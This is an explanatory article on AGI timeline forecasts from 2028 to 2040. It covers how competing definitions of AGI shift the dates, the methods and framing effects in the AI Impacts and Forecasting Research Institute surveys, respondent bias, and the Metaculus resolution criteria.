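# When will AGI arrive? Forecasts from 2028 to 2040 and how the definition changes them

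## What an AGI date refers to, and where 2028 and 2040 come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, come from AI researchers, company executives, survey organisations and users of forecasting websites. Policymakers and investors take an interest in them. Most central estimates from 2026 fall between 2028 and 2040, but AGI has no agreed definition, so two forecasters may be predicting quite different events.

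*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a November 2026 conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in 2027. Erdil's central estimate for "full automation" is 2040. The dates are thirteen years apart, but Kokotajlo is forecasting when a very capable system will exist, and Erdil when work will be automated. A laboratory could have such a system for years before all work was automated.

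Patel also reports how likely each man thinks it is that an intelligence explosion (rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI systems) will yield AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, which both agreed was not a huge difference. They still disagree when considering the same event, but by much less than their AGI dates suggest.

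### Medians, percentiles and intervals

Erdil's 2040 is a median, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. It is one point on the forecaster's probability distribution, which is the set of chances they give to each possible year.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2034, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2035 and 2060, and a 10% chance that it arrives later or not at all. Her 10th percentile is 2028, because she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then. Adding the probabilities for the later periods puts her 50th percentile, the median, at 2034 and her 90th percentile at 2060. Her 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, or from 2028 to 2060.

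If she gives only the year 2034, her listeners cannot tell that she spreads 40% of her probability over the 26 years after the median and another 40% over only the few years before it, or that she sees a one in five chance of a date outside the interval. AGI forecasts are often lopsided in this way because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for a very long time.

### The main definitions

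*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. The definitions that matter most for forecasts are roughly as follows, from least to most demanding.

- A list of tests. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus need a question that somebody can eventually mark as settled, so they replace "AGI" with concrete feats that an observer can verify. Sarma and colleagues think that these criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions, and that this probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from expert surveys.
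- The cognitive range of an educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", which is to say in both the breadth and the depth of its skills. The paper takes its account of human abilities from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a looser wording of the same kind, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes: a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".
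- Most remote or knowledge work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. A tighter version, which the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is AI able to "replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, a body that studies forecasting, works with a stricter test again. According to the Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the AI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.
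- The level of top experts in nearly all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's wording is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Sarma and colleagues count adapting to new situations and learning new skills among the tasks.
- Every task. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and calls this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).
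- Every occupation. The same surveys include full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable.
- Transformation of the economy. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers have often turned this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or into the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

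This order is only approximate. A system has to reach the educated-adult standard in every part of the cognitive profile, which makes the standard harder to meet than it sounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems researchers had tested by 2025 failed because they were very weak at storing long-term memories, although they were highly proficient in knowledge-heavy areas. A system like that might take over a good deal of remote work, if employers found ways around its memory, and still not count as AGI by the Hendrycks definition. A system could also meet the definition and still make a poor employee, because the definition leaves out the ability to act independently and does not settle whether a system may pass by answering prompts.

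Hassabis's standard is also hard to place because it may include a test that hardly any educated adult could pass. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If that test is part of his definition, his "human-level" is closer to the top experts than to the typical person.

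Researchers use the abbreviation HLMI for two different thresholds. In the AI Impacts surveys, it means machines that can do every task, which presumably includes physical work and so requires robots as well as software. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a threshold nearer the middle of the list. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions, and in one passage they apply the weaker one to the AI Impacts results. The survey median of 2047 they report is for the definition that covers every task.

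The step from every task to every occupation is stranger, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too, yet the researchers' median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after their median for every task. The list puts occupations after tasks because of how people answered, and there is little logical reason for that order.

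Transformation need not come after AGI either. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser distinguished how general a system is from how intelligent it is, which current talk of AGI tends to merge. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A fairly narrow system could change the world a great deal if its field were important, and several forecasters think AI research is such a field. The AI Futures Project therefore also dates two milestones short of AGI. The automated coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the best human researchers with no AI.

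Some forecasts give a date without defining AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the following twelve months with just the words "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anybody will grade it. The prediction might come true quickly on a lenient list of tests, but it would be extremely unlikely to on the every-occupation standard.

### Capability, deployment and social change

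A forecaster who has settled on a definition of AGI still has to choose which stage of the technology the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when companies build the capability into widely used products and workflows, before society is broadly affected. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

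Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045", and note that both may be correct. A company might have a system in 2030 that matches people at most valuable work, but legal, regulatory or strategic constraints might keep it in-house for a while, and customers would then need time to reorganise their work around it. If this took fifteen years, the system would barely affect employment figures until 2045.

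Fifteen years is short by historical standards. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. A similar lag from 2030 would put the effects of AGI between 2050 and 2070, which makes the imaginary economist's forecast look early. Sarma and colleagues note reasons AI might spread faster: cloud services can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than the possibility that AI would help to deploy itself. Trying a chatbot takes a person a few minutes, while rebuilding a firm around one takes far longer, and electric motors could not speed up their own adoption as AI might.

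The stage to watch depends on the purpose of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow capabilities, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before anyone deploys it widely, whereas labour and education policy can follow economic effects and so has more time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post of November 2026, divides the sequence into more stages and includes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could in principle come well before any large change in employment, so a reader who worries mainly about loss of control can't take reassurance from a forecast about jobs in 2045.

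### What the 2028 to 2040 range is

The range from 2028 to 2040 summarizes central estimates, mostly medians, from different people using different definitions. No study produced it, and it is not an 80% interval, which would leave a 10% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 10% chance after 2040. One person's interval can be many times wider, such as Ord's, which runs from 3 years to 100.

Hassabis is near the early end of the range. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, so in about 2028 or 2029. Ord is near the late end, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI. Some forecasts fall outside the range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June report,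 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives 2050, assuming that most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

These four years refer to four different thresholds, but that cannot explain the whole spread. If it did, the more demanding events would have later dates. Ord defines transformative AI as a system that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That is surely at least as demanding as the panel's standard for non-physical work, yet his median is twelve years earlier than the panel's. Ord and the panel's median expert must therefore disagree about how fast AI will advance. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often have very different views about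 timelines.

The early end of the range has also been moving. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder. That is a lower threshold than the superhuman researcher, which the group now expects in 2027. Hassabis had spoken of five to ten years as recently as December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The 2028 figure is best read as a snapshot of a year in which several prominent forecasters revised their dates. Based on the November forecasts alone, the early end of the range would fall in 2027.

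### Forecasting a vague threshold

Ord disagrees with the many commentators who have called the term AGI useless because it has so many definitions. In Forethought's essay, he compares the forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain that rises into the clouds. A faint haze gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres ahead, then thins until they all agree that they are above the clouds. No single step took them into the cloud, but at some point they were certainly inside it. The idea of the cloud was still useful, because they knew to rope themselves together and bring cameras. In Ord's comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it.

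The hikers got most of the benefit while planning their route on the ground. Once they were inside the haze, arguing about whether they had reached the cloud would have helped them very little. Ord thinks AI is now at about this stage. He would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than current systems, but he accepts that whether they qualify is already debatable. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

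Disagreement about when a system crossed the line affects early forecasts more than late ones. If reasonable people could disagree by three years, that would hardly matter to someone whose median is 2050, but it would be longer than the whole remaining wait for someone whose median is 2028. Ord suggests forecasting dramatic changes in the world instead, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Such events would be much harder to argue about afterwards. They might still happen many years apart, so a forecaster who follows his suggestion should say which one the date is for.

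## Surveys that ask the same experts about different milestones

When two forecasters give different dates for AGI, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their definitions, because they usually disagree about AI as well. A large survey can separate the two by dividing its experts into groups at random and asking each group a different question. The groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the questions.

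AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in this way four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round in full. The team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses.

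### Every task and every occupation

In the survey, AI Impacts asked each participant one of two questions about human-level AI. One group, which gave 1,714 usable answers, estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the standard that covers every task, would be feasible. The other group, which gave 774, estimated the same for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

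Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption by employers should not have affected either date.

The 69-year gap is between the dates for a 50% chance, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance were closer, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. In the 2022 survey, a year earlier, the 50% dates were 2060 and 2164.

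Such a gap would make sense under the older, weaker definition of HLMI that Sarma and colleagues attach to it, because most professions should become automatable before the last one does. The gap is much more puzzling when the first question is about every task.

### From individual answers to a single year

Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability instead of a single year for AGI. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

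Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, choosing the closest match from the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and trail off to the right. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves. The published date for HLMI is 2047, the year when this average passes 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. When the fit was poor, the curve tended to miss the 10% or the 90% answer. One participant thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. Poor fits like this badly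 distort individual views, but Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves hardly changed the combined forecast.

The averaging has a larger effect on how the result should be read. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will do every job by 2060 and another is certain that they never will. Their average is 50% from 2060 onwards, although neither thinks the chance is near 50%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the occupation answers for 2080 and 2100, with a large cluster of researchers giving probabilities near zero and another giving probabilities near one. The year 2116 is roughly where the two clusters balance, and few of the researchers would give it as their own estimate. The cluster near zero also delays the date at which the average reaches higher probabilities. By the original method, the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

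None of this processing created the gap between tasks and occupations. It is already there in the raw answers, whose medians Adamczewski tabulates.

| Median answer in the 2023 survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
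| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

### The same event asked about in two ways

The HLMI column also shows a second discrepancy. Participants asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave 50% for 40 years. After curve-fitting and averaging, the figures are 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. The published 2047 combines the two.

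This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the definition of the milestone was identical and only the form of the question changed. The effect is large compared with the disputes these surveys are supposed to inform, since changing the form of the question moves the HLMI forecast from the very end of the 2028 to 2040 range to 17 years beyond it. Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

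Framing can have a much larger effect than this when people estimate very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite the report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Karger and colleagues collected estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI and other causes. College graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it came with examples of the odds of rare events. The survey's dates are probably less sensitive to framing, because AI researchers have more practice with numbers and a 50% date is easier to think about than a one-in-a-million risk. Grace and colleagues still count the framing effects as evidence against treating even the combined answer to any one question as an accurate guide.

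### Explaining the 69-year gap

Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for full automation of occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. The survey's definition of full automation even refers to a whole occupation as "the task". Read literally, HLMI is if anything the harder milestone, since it also includes tasks that nobody does for a living.

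Participants may have read the questions less literally, taking "task" to mean a short, self-contained piece of work such as translating a page, and "occupation" to mean years of dealing with whatever comes up. A researcher who read them this way could expect, without contradiction, that machines would do every task long before they could do every job. The HLMI date would then be a forecast for an easier threshold than the one the definition describes. Grace and colleagues allow that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions imply, but say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

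The HLMI group also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group did not, so a participant in it who feared a world war could reasonably give a later date. But such fears would have to be very strong to explain the results. For the next 20 years, the HLMI group gave an average chance of 34.7% and the FAOL group 12.3%. If the two milestones are the same event and a disruption would rule it out completely, the researchers would need to think a disruption about 65% likely within 20 years to produce that gap. They would need to think it even more likely if AI could sometimes arrive despite a disruption.

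Question order is a more promising explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, the FAOL group gave estimates for four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question. The HLMI group was not asked to name the hardest task.

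The survey also asked when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the result as 27 years, while the forecast for every task (HLMI) was 24 years. One task cannot take longer than all of them together, although the discrepancy is small and each task drew only around 250 answers. The combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers also fall after the one for HLMI. It seems that people asked about "every task" do not go through the difficult ones and check, and their HLMI dates might have been later if they had.

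The changes between surveys support the same conclusion. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If the researchers had based their general forecasts on particular abilities, the two sets of dates should have moved by more similar amounts. They more likely based the general forecasts on a broad impression of how AI was going. The 2023 survey was the first after the launch of ChatGPT.

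So the gap probably comes mostly from inconsistent answers to nearly equivalent questions, and partly from people who took "task" to mean something small. A survey could settle this by giving both groups the same assumption about disruption and the same preliminary questions. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), discussed the gap under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL", which the journal version changed to the more cautious "Differences between HLMI and FAOL".

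### Which date to use

One result from the survey favours 2047 over 2116, though it doesn't settle which date is right. Researchers were also asked how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forwards gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But the question covered only areas that AI researchers already work on, and "every task" includes many that they have neglected.

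Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI result, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the answers to the two questions with equal weight, and his preferred method then gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski argues that Grace and colleagues already average over the fixed-year and fixed-probability versions, so they have no principled reason to keep tasks and occupations apart. This works if the two questions describe the same event, but if some participants took them to mean different things, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't estimate either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling. The wide span from 2048 to 2103 is probably more useful than the single date, because it at least shows how unsettled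 the researchers' views are.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the survey's forecast dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
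|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has appeared in four separate samples, so it is unlikely to be an accident of who answered. It has narrowed since 2022, mainly because the forecast date for automating occupations has moved earlier by more than the other date, but it is still 56 years.

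The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by a different team that also gave 2060. The date then moved 18 years earlier in little more than two years. In 2016 the researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away.

The participants answered 21 months before publication, so they had not seen any system released in 2025 or 2026. If the recent trend continued, a survey in late 2026 would give a date earlier than 2042, perhaps one inside the 2028 to 2040 range. But the trend is based on only three surveys, and its largest shift came in a single year.

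### A panel that dates agreement about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The eighth wave of questions, on AGI, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

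The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is based on human performance in 2025, so it does not rise if workers improve. A footnote on the institute's page describes the milestone less precisely, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sets a higher standard of skill and omits the cost limit.

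Panelists gave only indirect estimates of when a system would pass. They first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happens at all. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

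That condition makes 2050 earlier than an ordinary median would be, since it excludes the 20% of cases in which the panel has not agreed by 2100, whether because AGI comes later, never comes or remains in dispute. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of agreement of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions, but 2050 is about seven years too early for the experts' even-odds date for AGI.

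The AI Impacts dates have no such condition. The average counted an answer of "never" as a date 100 million years away, so the possibility that HLMI never arrives makes the combined forecast later. But respondents also had to assume no major disruption to science, which makes it earlier.

HLMI is clearly a harder threshold than the panel's AGI, yet its date is 2042, against about 2057 for the panel. HLMI allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's AGI involves no physical work and allows the machine to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job. The panel's date may be later partly because panelists were forecasting when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be years after a system first qualified. The rest of the gap could reflect different beliefs about AI. But the form of the question alone shifted the HLMI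 date by 17 years, so a 15-year difference between two questionnaires is weak evidence that the groups disagree.

The panel gave more concrete answers about a nearer milestone, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would succeed at 80% of these tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between a system that can reliably do a day's programming and general agreement that AGI exists. Forecasters who think such a system would soon lead to AGI, because AI will speed up AI research, would disagree with the experts mainly about the length of that gap. In the same wave, the institute also asked what could enable or block AGI by 2040.

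The panelists now expect AI to be slightly more important in 2040 than they did in mid-2025. In both surveys, they rated its likely importance that year on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered twice, a change in the sample cannot have caused these increases.

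### When 23% of a panel is not a 23% chance

An earlier LEAP question, from 2025, described scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, one of them "rapid". The institute's report originally presented the result for that scenario as the experts' probability that it would happen. A forum user called titotal was among those who objected. The report now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario, a correction noted in a comment under the institute's forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

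An expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. She also expects one panelist in six to choose "rapid" if progress is slower, because the scenarios are vague and people judge them differently. She would then forecast a share of 23%, with 8 points from the first case (80% of 10%) and 15 from the second (one-sixth of 90%). An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects every panelist to identify the correct scenario would also answer 23%.

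The AGI question in wave 8 also relies on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the chance that more than half will agree. The 80% can therefore be read as the probability of a definite event, but that event is the panel's agreement, which could come late or be wrong.

### Whether AGI needs a breakthrough

Some surveys also ask whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. A small poll from October 2026 suggests that many researchers who say no still do not give late dates for AGI. The publication Cybernews ran the poll online with 103 people who had written AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

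The same poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of the researchers must have said both that it needs one and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon. A sample of 103 people is too small to support strong conclusions about the field as a whole, but the overlap shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI early.

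### Who answers

All of these results depend on who chose to take part. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

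The shortfall from Asia pushes the date later, because researchers who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The effect must be small, because raising their share of respondents in that comparison from about 39% to the share expected with equal response rates would move the average by less than a year.

The missing industry researchers could matter more. Only 10% of those invited to the fourth survey responded, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented as well, because AI Impacts takes its names from venues where those companies publish less and less. The people who work on the most advanced systems therefore have little weight in the result. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that the academics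 were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies. If academics also expect longer timelines, the surveys give later dates than a survey of the whole field would.

Company researchers are not neutral judges, however. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to the staff of their own company, Anthropic. They found that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's employees see new systems before other people do, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work there, often because they already believed that AI would soon be very powerful.

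Self-selection can also make survey forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Müller and Bostrom's older survey is a clear example. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), its most eager respondents were specialists in building general intelligence, who might be expected to think it is near, and only 29 of the 170 participants were among the most cited researchers in AI.

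The AI Impacts team tried to avoid selection bias by telling people as little as possible about the subject before they agreed to take part. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the result. The rest were forecasting something they said they had not thought about a great deal, which may be why the wording of the question changed their answers so much.

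## Definitions written as tests, and what today's systems score on them

The Forecasting Research Institute settles its AGI question by asking a panel. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public predictions, settles its own AGI questions with lists of tasks, such as passing an exam. A system qualifies once it can do everything on a question's list.

Defining AGI as a list of feats makes the questions answerable, but the forecasts are then about those feats rather than general intelligence. Whoever writes such a list assumes that only a generally intelligent system could manage each feat, and may be wrong. Many people assumed this about chess until a program that could only play chess beat the world champion. Lists also go out of date. The Metaculus questions are from 2020, when researchers often tested AI on pronoun puzzles and old video games, and someone writing a list today would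 probably choose neither.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus opened the easier question in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It later changed the title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, so feats that once counted as AGI now count only as a weak form of it. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Metaculus opened in August 2020, requires a harder list of feats.

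Both lists include a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The easier list also includes Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that readers interpret using common sense. In "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" must refer to the jug.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
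| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could do it all easily | At least some people could do each part |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | An average of 90% on exam questions from dozens of fields, and at least 75% in every field |
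| Problem solving | The 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, with a robot body |
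| Single system | Required | Required |

In an adversarial Turing test, judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions", according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the harder question. The single-system rule stops a developer from combining four specialised programs and calling the result AGI. On the easier list, a system counts as unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or identify objects on the screen while it plays a game.

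### Why the easier question is still open

Current models are almost certainly capable of two of the four feats on the easier list, the Winograd schemas and the SAT. In the tests behind *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 earned full marks for common sense, which Winograd schemas test, and for mathematics from arithmetic to calculus. But the SAT feat allows no more than nine SAT papers in the training data. Companies rarely publish what is in their training data, but it includes enormous amounts of web text and very likely more than nine SAT papers, so a model could answer every question correctly and still break the rule.

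Today's systems are less certain to pass the video game test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, has completed Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see on the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But players can take their time over each move in FireRed, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, and GPT-5 scored zero for reaction time. The test's limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so a developer might be able to pause the game between moves, if the judges agreed to count this.

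The Loebner contest, which tested conversation, last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test. Contestants would need to pass as human, but companies generally train their models to say that they are AI.

The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Companies have little to gain from spending weeks on a 1984 video game just to resolve the question. If people dispute a claim, Anthony (2020), the user who wrote the question, votes on it with two AI experts of his choice. Close cases would therefore still depend on three people's opinions, although the criteria were meant to replace opinion with facts.

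### How the medians have moved

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that the median for the harder question fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years by early 2025. Dated copies of the Metaculus pages show later forecasts, and the Longterm Wiki holds copies from spring 2026.

| Date of copy | Median for weakly general AI | Median for the first general AI system |
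|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March and April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Forecasters on the harder question pushed their predicted date three years later during 2025, then reversed less than one year of that change. In October 2025, the middle half of their distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

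The median for the easier question has moved later in every copy. In July 2025 it was 22 months away, and a year later it was 25 months away. Models improved a great deal in that year, so forecasters very likely saw some progress towards a school exam and an Atari game. Many of them are probably forecasting when somebody will complete the formal demonstration, or when the judges will accept one. If so, August 2028 is a poor estimate of when AI will have the listed abilities, because AI may already have most of them.

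80,000 Hours argues that the harder question is too demanding in one respect and too lenient in others. It requires a system to build a model car, but robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and a system could do remote jobs or help with scientific research without that ability. None of the four criteria requires a system to pursue a goal independently over a long period or to have a new scientific idea, so a model could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

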